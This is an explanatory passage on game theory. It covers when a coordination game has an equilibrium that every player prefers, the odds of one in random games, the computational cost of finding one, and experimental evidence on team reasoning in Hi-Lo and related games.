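In a Cournot duopoly, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Suppose each firm can build a small plant that makes 2 units or a large one that makes 5. Production is free, and the price is 10 minus the total output.

| | Firm 2: small | Firm 2: large |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: small** | 12, 12 | 6, 15 |
| **Firm 1: large** | 15, 6 | 0, 0 |

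The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which one firm builds a large plant and the other a small one. Each firm prefers the equilibrium in which it has the large plant.

The theorem applies to this game if the two firms' choices are ordered in opposite ways, which the definition of a supermodular game allows. Choosing the large plant raises firm 1's payoff by 3 if firm 2 builds a small plant but lowers it by 6 if firm 2 builds a large one, so higher output by one firm makes higher output by the other less worthwhile. If "large" counts as firm 1's higher choice and "small" as firm 2's, each firm has more reason to make its higher choice when the other does.

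With these orders, firm 1 benefits when firm 2 moves up, because firm 2 then produces less, but firm 2 suffers when firm 1 moves up, because firm 1 then produces more. The spillovers have opposite signs, so the theorem implies that each firm's favourite equilibrium is the other's least preferred. The same reordering gives the same result for the drivers in Chicken, with going straight in place of the large plant.

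Relabelling doesn't help with three or more Cournot firms, because at least two of them would still have their outputs ordered the same way. For those two, higher output by one would still make raising output less profitable for the other. In the lecture slides *Supermodular Games*, Yildiz (2024) states that a linear Cournot game with more than two firms cannot be made supermodular.

### Complements are not enough, and the condition is not necessary

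Strategic complements alone do not guarantee a best equilibrium. Battle of the Sexes has them, as Echenique (2000) points out in *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities*. In the concert game, if Stravinsky counts as the higher choice, Ann's gain from choosing Stravinsky over Bach rises from −2 when Ben goes to Bach to 1 when he goes to Stravinsky. But the spillovers have no consistent sign. When Ben switches to Stravinsky, Ann loses 2 if she is at Bach and gains 1 if she is at Stravinsky. Neither of the theorem's conditions holds, so the theorem does not rank the two equilibria.

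Strategic complements are also a weak requirement because we can choose the orders. Vives and Vravosinos note that if we could choose them after finding a game's equilibria, most games would have strategic complements in the broad sense that best replies move upwards together. The players' agreement on the best equilibrium comes from the consistent direction of the spillovers.

A game can also have a best equilibrium without meeting the theorem's conditions. Sobel (2019), in *Iterated weak dominance and interval-dominance supermodular games*, gives this supermodular game, here with Ann and Ben as the players:

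| | Ben: high | Ben: low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: high** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: middle** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann: low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The pure equilibria are "both high" and "both low", and both players prefer "both high". But when Ben switches from low to high, Ann's payoff falls from 1 to 0 if she plays her lowest strategy and rises from 0 to 3 if she plays her highest, so she meets neither condition.

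In Sobel's example, the players also have a reason to expect the best equilibrium. "Middle" is never worse for Ann than "low", and it is better if Ben chooses "high". If Ben expects Ann to avoid "low" for this reason, he does better by choosing "high" whichever of her other strategies she picks, and Ann's best reply is then "high". The argument assumes that Ann avoids "low" even if she is almost sure that Ben will choose "low", in which case "middle" would hardly improve her expected payoff.

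### Economies stuck at low activity

Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, used complements and spillovers to explain how an economy could settle at a low level of activity even though everyone would prefer a higher one. In their model, identical players each choose a level of effort. Cooper and John compare only symmetric equilibria, in which everyone makes the same effort.

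Let V(x, e) be the payoff of a player who chooses effort x when everyone else chooses e, and suppose that V rises with e. A player who always chooses the best reply then becomes better off as e increases. The others' extra effort raises the player's payoff directly, and the player's own adjustment to a small increase in e adds almost nothing, because a small change from the best effort barely affects the payoff. In a symmetric equilibrium, the best reply to e is e itself, so symmetric equilibria with more effort are better for everyone.

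This ranking requires positive spillovers but not strategic complements. Without complements, though, there would be only one symmetric equilibrium to rank, because several can exist only if the best reply somewhere rises at least one-for-one with the others' effort.

One example is a search model that Milgrom and Roberts adapt from the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose two traders look for each other. If one makes effort x and the other makes effort y, the first receives xy from the chance of meeting, minus a search cost of x³/3. The best reply to y is √y, so in equilibrium either both choose 0 or both choose 1. Each trader gets 0 if both choose 0 and 2/3 if both choose 1, so the equilibrium at 1 is best for both.

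But even this best equilibrium is inefficient. If both traders chose 2, each would get 4 − 8/3 = 4/3, twice their equilibrium payoff. This isn't an equilibrium because a trader who expects an effort of 2 from the other prefers to choose √2, or about 1.4. When both efforts are 1, a trader who slightly increased effort would help the other and barely reduce their own payoff, but would gain nothing by doing so. Cooper and John prove that positive spillovers always make a symmetric equilibrium inefficient in their model, where equilibrium effort is below the maximum. In the original three-firm game, "All" is efficient because no firm can do more than adopt.

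Even if a better outcome is possible, the traders may not be able to reach it by agreement, because each would break a promise to choose 2. In *Strongly Coalition-Proof Equilibria in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts found that if every player's payoff increases with the others' strategies, the largest equilibrium is the only one that is "strongly coalition-proof", meaning that no group of players can upset it with a joint change that the group's members would have an incentive to keep to.

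The low equilibrium in the search example is unstable. If each trader expects an effort of 0.1 from the other, each replies with about 0.32, then with 0.56, and their efforts climb towards 1. Cooper and John point out that this happens if, at the equilibrium, a player's best reply rises more than one-for-one with the others' effort. An economy can remain stuck only at an equilibrium where small increases die out. "None" in the three-firm game is such an equilibrium, because a firm that adopts alone loses 3 and gives no other firm enough reason to follow. Experiments on effort games, described in the section on the weakest link, test whether groups get stuck in practice.

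### Other guarantees

Three simpler conditions also guarantee agreement, though the last does so only within a restricted set of equilibria.

- **Identical payoffs.** If all players in a finite game receive the same payoff in every outcome, the outcome with the highest payoff is a best equilibrium, because no deviation can raise it.
- **Two-player zero-sum games.** If one player's gain is always the other's loss, all pure equilibria give the same payoffs, so each is best in the weak sense. Suppose (a, b) and (c, d) are equilibria and u is the first player's payoff. Then u(a, b) ≥ u(c, b) because a is a best reply to b, and u(c, b) ≥ u(c, d) because d is the second player's best reply to c. Exchanging the two equilibria gives the opposite inequality.
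- **Symmetric equilibria of a symmetric game.** All players receive the same payoff in any one of these equilibria, so if there are finitely many, the one with the highest payoff is best among them.

Players with identical payoffs have no conflict of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. Milgrom and Roberts consider managers who all want to maximize their firm's profit, each controlling one part of the business. The most profitable plan is an equilibrium, but the managers can also settle on a less profitable plan that none of them can improve by changing only their own part.

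The guarantee for symmetric equilibria does not cover asymmetric ones, which some players may prefer. According to Vives and Vravosinos, all the pure equilibria of a symmetric game are symmetric if each player chooses a single number and the gain from a higher choice strictly increases with the others' choices. If one player chose more than another in equilibrium, the player choosing less would face higher choices from the others, and so would have a stronger reason to choose more.

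### Games with a potential

Another well-known property guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists but not that one is best. An exact potential is a function P of everyone's choices that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy:

uᵢ(a, t) − uᵢ(b, t) = P(a, t) − P(b, t).

In a finite game, some strategy profile maximizes P. That profile is a pure equilibrium, because any profitable deviation would raise P further. Players who make profitable changes one at a time also reach an equilibrium eventually, because every such change increases P.

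The concert game has a potential function, which equals 2 if Ann and Ben go to the same concert, 1 if each goes to their own favourite and 0 if each goes to the other's favourite. No equilibrium of this game is best for both players, so having a potential function does not guarantee that a game has an equilibrium that is best for everyone.

Even when a best equilibrium exists, the potential may be highest somewhere else. *Potential Games* (Yildiz 2024) gives a formula for games in which players choose whether to take an action and receive 0 if they don't. The potential is the sum of what each adopter would earn if there were one adopter, two adopters, and so on up to the actual number. In the original three-firm game these payoffs are −3, −1 and 1, so the potential is 0 with no adopters, −3 with one, −4 with two and −3 with three. It is highest when no firm adopts, which is the worse equilibrium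 for every firm.

In games like this, the equilibrium that maximizes the potential is the safer one, in a sense that extends risk dominance to more than two players. If a firm thinks that zero, one or two other adopters are equally likely, it expects (−3 − 1 + 1)/3 = −1 from adopting, so it stays out.

The potential cannot identify a best equilibrium because it measures only incentives. Each player's payoff equals P plus an amount that depends only on the other players' choices. That amount never affects what the player wants to do, but it can determine which equilibrium the player prefers. Suppose firm 3 must pay 1 for each other firm that adopts, whether or not it adopts itself. No firm's gain from adopting changes, so the potential and the equilibria stay the same. But "all" now gives payoffs of (1, 1, −1) and "none" gives (0, 0, 0), so there is no longer a best equilibrium.

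### Why it matters that the equilibria are pure

A best equilibrium only has to be at least as good for every player as the other pure equilibria, so a mixed equilibrium can still be better for everyone. In the game below, Ann and Ben can coordinate on A or B, or play a version of matching pennies with H and T.

| | Ben: A | Ben: B | Ben: H | Ben: T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
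| **Ann: B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: H** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 6, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **Ann: T** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 6 | 6, 4 |

The only pure equilibria are both players choosing A, which pays (1, 1), and both choosing B, which pays (2, 2). In each of the four cells where both choose H or T, the player who gets 4 could get 6 by switching to the other of these two. But if each player chooses between H and T with equal probability, each gets 5 on average and would get 0 by switching to A or B. This is a mixed equilibrium that both players prefer to the best pure one.

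This cannot happen in a supermodular game where every player receives positive spillovers. Let y be the largest pure equilibrium, and consider any mixed equilibrium. As explained above, it uses only strategies at or below those in y. Take any outcome that can occur in it, in which player i chooses a and the others choose t. Then

uᵢ(a, t) ≤ uᵢ(a, y₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(y).

The first inequality holds because the other players' actions are at least as high in y as in t, and the second because yᵢ is a best reply to y₋ᵢ. Every outcome that can occur gives player i at most uᵢ(y), so player i's average payoff is also at most uᵢ(y).

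The first inequality needs positive spillovers at a, which may be any strategy that player i uses in the mixed equilibrium. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem assumes positive spillovers only at the lowest strategy, which is enough because increasing differences extend them to all higher strategies, as in the theorem's proof.

The same inequalities apply to correlated equilibria, since these also use only strategies at or below those in y. So when all the spillovers are positive, private recommendations cannot give any player more than the largest equilibrium does, although they help both drivers in Chicken. A player could do better than in that equilibrium only if someone chose a higher strategy than in y, as the traders would if each made an effort of 2.

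## How often a best equilibrium exists when payoffs are random

Some payoff structures guarantee a best equilibrium, while games like Chicken have none. We can see how common each case is by counting all the small games of a given kind, or by drawing the payoffs of larger games at random.

### All two-by-two games without ties

Suppose Ann and Ben each have two strategies and rank the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) without ties. Each player has 4! = 24 possible rankings, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 payoff tables.

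Two pure equilibria cannot share a column or a row, because Ann has only one best payoff in each column and Ben has only one in each row. They must therefore lie on a diagonal, such as top left and bottom right. For both of these cells to be equilibria, Ann must prefer the top cell in the left column and the bottom cell in the right column. Each condition holds in half of her rankings, and the two involve different cells, so both hold in 6 of the 24. Ben also has 6 suitable rankings, which makes 36 tables. The other diagonal adds 36 more, for a total of 72.

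Ann prefers the top-left equilibrium in three of her six rankings and the bottom-right one in the other three. The same is true of Ben. They therefore agree in 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 18 of the 36 tables with equilibria on this diagonal. The other diagonal gives the same count, so 36 of the 72 tables with two pure equilibria have one that is best for both players.

In all 72 tables, each player's favourite equilibrium is also that player's favourite outcome. Ann prefers her favourite equilibrium to the other cell in its column and to the other equilibrium, which she prefers to the remaining cell. Her favourite therefore has the top rank, 4, and she can rank the other three outcomes in only three ways. The table gives the names of the games that result if Ben's ranking follows the same pattern as hers.

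| Other equilibrium | Ann aims for her favourite, but they miss | Ann aims for the other, but they miss | Ben has the same favourite | Ben has the other favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Concert game with a shared favourite | Battle of the Sexes |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Assurance game | Leader |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stag hunt | Chicken |

Ann ranks the outcomes in the same way in Chicken as in the stag hunt. The stag hunt has a best equilibrium and Chicken does not, simply because of which equilibrium Ben prefers. (The concert game with payoffs of 0 for missing each other has ties, so it is not one of the 576 tables. The version in which going alone to one's favourite is worth 4 is one of them.)

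Many of the 576 tables differ only in the order of the rows or columns. *TMGBench* (2024), a set of test problems based on these games, groups the tables into 144 classes of four. Of these classes, 18 have two pure equilibria, 108 have one and 18 have none. If we also ignore which player is which, 78 games remain, according to Bárány, Lee and Shubik's *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*. It lists 11 games with two equilibria, but there are 12. Six are named above, and in the other six Ann's and Ben's rankings follow different patterns. Half of the 12 have a best equilibrium.

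### More players and more equilibria

Now let n players have any finite number of strategies, and draw every payoff independently. Each player's payoffs come from a continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. If the game turns out to have exactly K pure equilibria, the probability that one of them is best for every player is

K × (1/K)ⁿ = K¹⁻ⁿ.

This formula and the percentages below that rely on it are direct calculations, not figures from the literature.

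To prove the formula, we can divide the outcomes into lines for each player, where the outcomes on a line differ only in that player's strategy. In a two-player game, Ann's lines are the columns and Ben's are the rows. A pure equilibrium gives each player their highest payoff on the line that contains it. Without ties, two equilibria therefore never share a line, as Powers (1990) observes in *Limiting Distributions of the Number of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*.

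For each player, the K equilibria are thus the highest points of K separate lines. Each line contains the same number of independent draws, and the position of the highest draw is independent of its value. Every order of the K equilibria is therefore equally likely for that player, whatever order the other players have. A particular equilibrium is one player's favourite with probability 1/K and everyone's favourite with probability (1/K)ⁿ. At most one equilibrium can be everyone's favourite, so adding this probability over the K equilibria gives the formula.

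| Pure equilibria | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/9 |

A best equilibrium exists only if every player has the same favourite. The players' favourites are independent, so this quickly becomes rare as players are added. With ten players and at least two equilibria, the probability is at most 1/512, however many strategies the players have.

### How many equilibria a random game has

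A random game has one pure equilibrium on average, whatever its size. Each of its M outcomes is an equilibrium with probability 1/M, because it must give every player the highest payoff they can get while the other players' strategies stay fixed.

Powers proved that as the number of strategies grows for at least two players, the number of pure equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. This distribution typically describes how many of a large number of unlikely, nearly independent events occur. The probability of exactly K equilibria approaches 1/(e × K!), where e is about 2.718. Large games therefore have no pure equilibrium about 37% of the time, exactly one about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) credits Arratia and colleagues, and Rinott and Scarsini, with proving the same limit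 as the number of players grows.

Averaging K¹⁻ⁿ over the Poisson probabilities for K = 2, 3 and so on gives the chance that a large game with several equilibria has a best one. The chance is about 44% for two players, 20% for three and 0.14% for ten. The next table shows how two-player games approach the 44% limit.

| Strategies per player | No pure equilibrium | One | Two or more | Best equilibrium exists, given two or more |
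|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 58.0% | 20.6% | 49% |
| 10 | 32.8% | 41.0% | 26.1% | 46% |
| Limit | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% | 44% |

The probability in the last column falls slowly because even large games rarely have more than two or three pure equilibria.

### Symmetric games

Many of the games people study are symmetric, and symmetry makes multiple equilibria much more common. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, counted the symmetric games with two players, three strategies each and no ties, and found that 44.44% have two pure equilibria and 14.81% have three. So about 59% of these games have more than one, compared with 21% of three-by-three games in general.

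In a symmetric game, if Ann and Ben choose different strategies in an equilibrium, swapping their strategies gives another equilibrium with the payoffs swapped. If both choose the same strategy in Ann's favourite equilibrium, it is also Ben's favourite. Otherwise, Ben's favourite is hers with the strategies swapped, and no equilibrium is best for both.

Among symmetric three-by-three games with several pure equilibria, exactly half have a best one. *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* shows that, as symmetric games grow larger, the number of equilibria in which both players choose the same strategy approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the number of mirror-image pairs of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1/2. In this limit, a best equilibrium exists in about 46% of the games with several pure equilibria, close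 to the 44% for games without symmetry.

### Shared and opposed interests

Independent payoffs describe most real games poorly. When two firms both profit from using the same standard, an outcome that is good for one is likely to be good for the other, but when they compete for customers, it is likely to be bad for the other. Bárány and colleagues point out that games of pure coordination and pure opposition matter in practice, although their share of all games shrinks toward zero as the number of strategies grows.

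Rinott and Scarsini (2000), in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*, studied games in which payoffs are independent across outcomes, but the players' payoffs in the same outcome can depend on each other. As the number of players or strategies grows, the mean number of pure equilibria stays at 1 if there is no such dependence, but the number of pure equilibria grows without limit if the dependence is positive and falls to zero if it is negative.

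Suppose Ann and Ben have ten strategies each and payoffs are drawn at random. At one extreme, they always receive the same payoff. An outcome is then an equilibrium when its payoff is the highest of the 19 in its row and column, so a game has 100/19, or about 5.3, pure equilibria on average. At the other extreme, one player's gain is always the other's loss. Ann's payoff at an equilibrium must then be the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, and fewer than one game in 9,000 has a pure equilibrium.

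We can see how this affects agreement using a model from *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (2022). Each outcome gives both players the same random payoff with probability p, and independent payoffs otherwise. For a version with conflicting interests, we replace the shared payoffs with opposed ones, so that Ben ranks those outcomes in the reverse of Ann's order. The table shows the results for two-by-two games with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1.

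| Payoffs in each outcome | Two equilibria | Best equilibrium exists, given two |
|---|---|---|
| Always opposed | 0% | – |
| Opposed with probability 1/2 | 5.0% | 49.5% |
| Independent | 12.5% | 50% |
| Shared with probability 1/2 | 21.7% | 72% |
| Always shared | 33.3% | 100% |

Shared interests make multiple equilibria more common and make players more likely to agree on which is best. Opposed interests mainly make multiple equilibria rarer, and in this model they barely change how often players agree when there are two. Ann and Ben always disagree if both equilibria have opposed payoffs, but if only one does, the other is often better for both players, which nearly offsets those disagreements. Correlation between the players' payoffs has a clearer effect on agreement if payoffs are normally distributed. In a two-by-two game with two equilibria, the chance that one is best for both players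 is then below one half for any negative correlation and above one half for any positive correlation.

If each outcome has a fixed probability p of giving both players exactly the same payoff, a best equilibrium becomes almost certain as the table grows. With m strategies each, about p × m² outcomes have shared payoffs. The highest of these is almost always an equilibrium, because only the 2m − 2 other outcomes in its row and column could give a player a reason to switch. An outcome with independent payoffs could be a better equilibrium for Ann only if it gave her a higher payoff and was also Ben's best reply, which becomes very unlikely. This need not happen if the payoffs are only loosely correlated, because the equilibrium with Ann's highest payoff may then give Ben slightly less than another equilibrium would.

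Powers found the same Poisson limit when payoffs can tie but ties become rare as the game grows. If each player has two strategies and the chance of a tie stays fixed as players are added, the number of pure equilibria instead grows without limit.

### The cost of checking a particular game

These percentages describe collections of games. For a particular game, we can look for an equilibrium that gives every player at least as high a payoff as any other equilibrium does. This is easy with a full payoff table. Gottlob and colleagues proved that a computer can find a pure equilibrium using memory that grows only with the logarithm of the table's size. Comparing the equilibria to find a best one needs little more memory.

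The difficulty arises in compactly described games with many players, where even deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Gottlob and colleagues proved that this holds even when the network of who affects whom has no cycles, provided that players can have many neighbours and payoffs can be given by a formula instead of a table.

Gottlob and colleagues also showed that the problem remains hard even when one equilibrium is known. It is co-NP-complete to decide whether a given equilibrium is "Pareto", which in their sense means that no other pure equilibrium gives every player strictly more. Finding one that does proves that the given equilibrium isn't Pareto, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm in every case that none exists. This holds even when each player has three neighbours and the number of strategies is fixed.

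Checking whether a given equilibrium is best for everyone is just as hard if each player's payoff may depend on everyone's choices. We can take any compactly described game with at least two players and payoffs above 1, and give every player the option of staying out. If anyone stays out, those who do get 1 and the rest get 0. Otherwise, the original payoffs apply. Everyone staying out is now an equilibrium, and the only other pure equilibria are those of the original game, which give every player more than 1. Everyone staying out is the best equilibrium exactly when the original game has no pure equilibrium, so a fast way to check whether it is best would also quickly determine whether the original game has a pure equilibrium.

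For some large games, Gottlob and colleagues give a method that still finds pure and "Pareto" equilibria in polynomial time, which means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game's description. The method works if each player's payoff depends on the actions of only a few others and the network of these dependencies is close enough to a tree.

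## Hi-Lo: why players choose an obviously best equilibrium

Suppose Ann and Ben must each choose High or Low without communicating. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. The game theorist Michael Bacharach named this game Hi-Lo.

| | Ben: High | Ben: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: High** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann: Low** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two matching outcomes are strict equilibria. Because Ann and Ben receive the same payoff in every cell, there must be an equilibrium that is best for both, and here it is High. High both payoff-dominates and risk-dominates Low. It risk-dominates because the product of the players' losses from deviating alone is 4 at High and 1 at Low.

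Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that almost everyone who plays this game in an experiment chooses High. Explaining why they should is surprisingly hard.

### Why rationality alone does not exclude Low

Let q be the probability that Ben chooses High. Ann expects 2q from High and 1 − q from Low, so High is better for her if q is more than 1/3. Her best choice therefore depends on how likely Ben is to choose High. She can try to work this out by considering his problem, but his best choice depends in the same way on how likely she is to choose High.

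Common knowledge that both players are rational, in the sense of maximizing their expected payoffs, does not rule out Low. It excludes a strategy only if the strategy is not a best reply to any belief that a player could reasonably hold. As van Damme explains, we can find the strategies that survive by repeatedly removing those that are never a best reply to what remains. In Hi-Lo, this removes nothing. Ann can rationally choose Low because she expects Ben to choose Low, which she can expect because she thinks he expects Low from her, and so on without end.

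Ann and Ben could even fail to match. If Ann expects Ben to choose High and Ben expects Ann to choose Low, she will choose High and he will choose Low, each making the best choice given a mistaken belief.

Caring about each other doesn't help either. Suppose Ann maximizes a weighted average of her own payoff and Ben's. Gold and Colman point out that the two payoffs are equal in every cell, so the average equals her own payoff whatever the weights are, and even two completely unselfish players would face the same table.

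### Payoff dominance as a principle of rationality

Harsanyi and Selten dealt with the problem by adding the principle that rational players choose a payoff-dominant equilibrium if there is one. The philosopher David Gauthier had defended a similar principle in *Coordination* (1975). His principle says that if exactly one equilibrium is both efficient and best for everyone, and the players regard each other as rational and see their situation in the same way, each should do their part in that equilibrium.

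The argument for the principle is that a theory of rational choice should help people do as well as possible. Suppose Ann and Ben both know the correct theory and follow it. They each get 2 if it recommends High, 1 if it recommends Low, and 2/3 on average if it recommends the mixed equilibrium. All three recommendations are self-enforcing, so Ann and Ben have no reason to accept a theory that gives them both less than 2.

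But this argument compares cases in which both players follow the same theory, and Ann controls only her own choice. If Ben follows a theory that recommends Low, she does worse by following the better theory, which recommends High. Choosing a theory is therefore another game of Hi-Lo. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal Points Revisited*, call the principle arbitrary for this reason. A player should choose the payoff-dominant strategy if the other is likely enough to do so, but the same is true of every other equilibrium strategy.

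According to Gold and Colman, Harsanyi and Selten considered the principle a temporary solution. Harsanyi later abandoned it because of Aumann's argument that in the stag hunt, a promise to aim for the better equilibrium may carry no information. That argument doesn't apply to Hi-Lo. If Ann and Ben could talk, Ann would only need to announce High for them to coordinate on it. She would have no reason to announce High if she intended to choose Low, because she would then want Ben to choose Low too.

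### Reasoning as a team

In the theory of team reasoning, which Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden developed, each player asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" Ann compares the four combinations of choices, sees that High with High is best for the pair, and does her part by choosing High. She doesn't need to predict what Ben will do, because his choice is part of the combination she is evaluating. If both players reason this way and know that they do, both choose High.

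This explanation keeps the usual idea of rationality as choosing the best means to a goal, and changes only who has the goal. Gold and Colman treat ordinary individual reasoning as the special case of a team with one member.

The main objection is that Ann still needs a reason to think as a member of a team. Bacharach regarded identifying with a group as a psychological process that games like Hi-Lo tend to trigger. Sugden regarded it as a choice that rationality allows but doesn't require. Gold and Colman conclude that attempts to prove it rational face problems that probably can't be overcome, and suggest looking to morality instead. Team reasoning therefore shows that High is rational for people who think of themselves as a pair. Someone who asks only "What should I do?" makes no mistake in reasoning, but can still conclude only that the best choice depends on what the other player does.

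Bacharach and Sugden also disagree about what a team reasoner should do when the other player may not be one. Bacharach's team reasoner estimates the probability that the other player identifies with the group, then does what is best for the team on average. Sugden's team reasoner needs some assurance that the other player will cooperate. In Sugden's later work, a team can settle on any convention that gives each member more than they could guarantee alone. A player of Hi-Lo can guarantee an average of 2/3 by choosing High with probability 1/3. Matching on Low pays 1, so it also qualifies, and this version of the theory no longer singles out High.

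### Expecting a random choice

Ann might treat Ben's two choices as equally likely. High is then worth ½ × 2 = 1 to her and Low is worth ½ × 1 = ½, so she chooses High. In level-k theory, this makes her a level-1 player, and players at higher levels also choose High because they expect it from the level below. Cognitive hierarchy theory is similar, except that players respond to a mixture of all the lower levels.

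This explanation assumes little about the players. Ann doesn't have to identify with Ben or know how he thinks. She doesn't even have to be right that he chooses at random, since High is better for her whenever he chooses it with probability above 1/3.

However, the argument contradicts its own assumption if both players are fully rational. Gold and Colman point out that if the argument is sound, Ben can work through it too and will choose High for certain, so his two choices are not equally likely, as the argument assumed. Level-k theory avoids the contradiction by assuming that players underestimate each other. It can explain how people with limited patience for such reasoning coordinate, but not why two players who know that both are rational should choose High.

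Psychologists have proposed other explanations for why players choose High. In social projection theory, Ann expects Ben to choose whatever she chooses, because people tend to expect others to be like themselves. In "strong Stackelberg" reasoning, she acts as if Ben could foresee her choice and reply to it. Either way, she compares a payoff of 2 if both choose High with 1 if both choose Low. But Ben's choice doesn't depend on hers, so she needs a reason to act as though it did.

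### Where the predictions separate

All these explanations predict High, so we need other games to find out which is correct. Suppose Ann and Ben each pick one of four cards and are paid only if they pick the same one. Three cards are worth 10 to each player and one is worth 9. Both players see the values, but the cards are in a different order for each, so they cannot tell the three tens apart. If both pick a ten, they match a third of the time and get 3.33 each on average. If both pick the nine, they get 9 each, so the nine is the best choice for the pair. *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden, 2017) explains that payoff dominance also selects the nine if the principle treats the identical tens alike. But a player who expects the other to pick each card with probability 1/4 expects 2.5 from a ten and 2.25 from the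 nine, and so picks a ten.

This prediction depends on how the player imagines a random choice. If Ann thinks that Ben is equally likely to choose "a ten" or "the nine", she expects 4.5 from the nine and 1.67 from a ten, so she picks the nine without any team reasoning. Bardsley and Ule argue that this ambiguity makes many earlier experiments hard to interpret.

The economist Herbert Gintis suggested a game in which two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, both players win that amount. If they don't, both lose the larger of the two. Matching on 10 is the best equilibrium, but against someone who chooses at random, choosing 10 loses 8 on average. Choosing 2 or 3 loses 5.2 on average, less than any other number.

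Team reasoning and payoff dominance lead to different choices in the prisoner's dilemma. If both suspects stay silent, they serve four years in total, compared with 16 if both confess and 30 if only one does, so a team would choose silence. Payoff dominance compares only equilibria, and the only equilibrium is for both to confess.

| Game | Payoff dominance | Team reasoning | Reply to a random choice |
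|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Lo | High | High | High |
| Three tens and a nine | Nine | Nine | A ten, or the nine if "a ten" counts as one option |
| Matching numbers with losses | 10 | 10 | 2 or 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Confess | Stay silent | Confess |

### Testing the explanations

*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested team reasoning against a version of cognitive hierarchy theory in which the least sophisticated players choose whatever attracts them, instead of at random, and more sophisticated players anticipate those choices. To measure the attractions, the experimenters had people just pick an option in some questions and guess what people would pick in others. They could then compare the answers with the choices of people who were trying to match a partner.

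The choices sometimes differed. When people had to match on Ford, Ferrari, Porsche or Jaguar, they most often chose Ford. This is a sensible choice for a team because Ford is the only one that isn't a luxury brand, even if few people would name it as their favorite. In many other games, the attractions predicted people's choices well.

The Amsterdam experiment strongly supported team reasoning, while the Nottingham experiment supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In games with several tens and one nine, large majorities in Amsterdam chose the nine, but players in Nottingham chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory. Bardsley and colleagues suggested that other games in the same sessions caused the difference. In Amsterdam, the obvious way to match in those games was to choose the odd one out, and players may have carried this idea over to the numbers. If so, a small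 change in context can determine whether people notice the best choice for the pair.

Bardsley and Ule ran their number game with 44 people in Amsterdam. Each person played once with a partner who chose their own number and once with a partner whose number a computer chose at random. The partner still received the winnings or losses in the second case, to keep the two situations as similar as possible. When the partner chose the number, 64% of people chose 10 and only 7% chose 2 or 3. When the computer chose it, 14% chose 10. Most people therefore didn't treat another person as a source of random numbers.

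People might have chosen 10 just because it is a prominent number. In a second experiment, with 90 people, Bardsley and Ule changed the winnings so that the best equilibrium was at 7, 8 or 5, and made it harder to find. In one version, a match on 8!/7! paid its full value while a match on any other number paid half. About half of the participants still chose the best number in each version. Some participants chose differently against a person than they did when a computer picked their partner's number to be the best for both. They mostly chose lower numbers against the person, which suggests that a few of them were protecting themselves against a partner who might get the arithmetic wrong.

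These results are strong evidence against the idea that people coordinate by replying to random play, at least in games like this. They support team reasoning less strongly, because payoff dominance, social projection and strong Stackelberg reasoning also predict that players will choose the best number, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

Team reasoning explains choices less well when the best choice for the pair looks unattractive. Faillo and colleagues had 126 students in Italy play 18 games in which two players tried to pick the same circle out of three. Two of the circles had mirror-image payoffs, such as (10, 9) and (9, 10), so only their position on the screen distinguished them. When the third circle paid (8, 7), only 1.6% of players chose it. Yet two players who each choose one of the other circles at random match half the time and average 4.75, less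 than the smaller payoff in the third circle. In another game, 89% chose the third circle when it gave equal payoffs and the other two gave unequal ones, although it was neither better nor worse for both players.

Neither team reasoning nor level-k theory explained the whole pattern. Faillo and colleagues tested each theory only on whether players chose the third circle more or less often than the one-in-three rate expected from random choice. Team reasoning was correct in 11 games and level-k theory in 12. The researchers concluded that people use both kinds of reasoning, and that the game affects which one they use.

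Players' messages about their choices also support this. In *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, van Elten and Penczynski (2019) had 142 students play in pairs, with each pair trying to match another pair's choice. Before their pair chose, each student wrote a message to persuade their teammate. When the two pairs had equal payoffs, the messages often contained team reasoning. When the payoffs were unequal, most writers instead started by assuming that an unsophisticated player would go for their own larger payoff. In one game, the options were three slices of a pie, two worth 6 each to everyone and one worth 5. One student recommended the 5 "because the answer is distinct", while another recommended the first 6 because people tend to prefer the first option they see.

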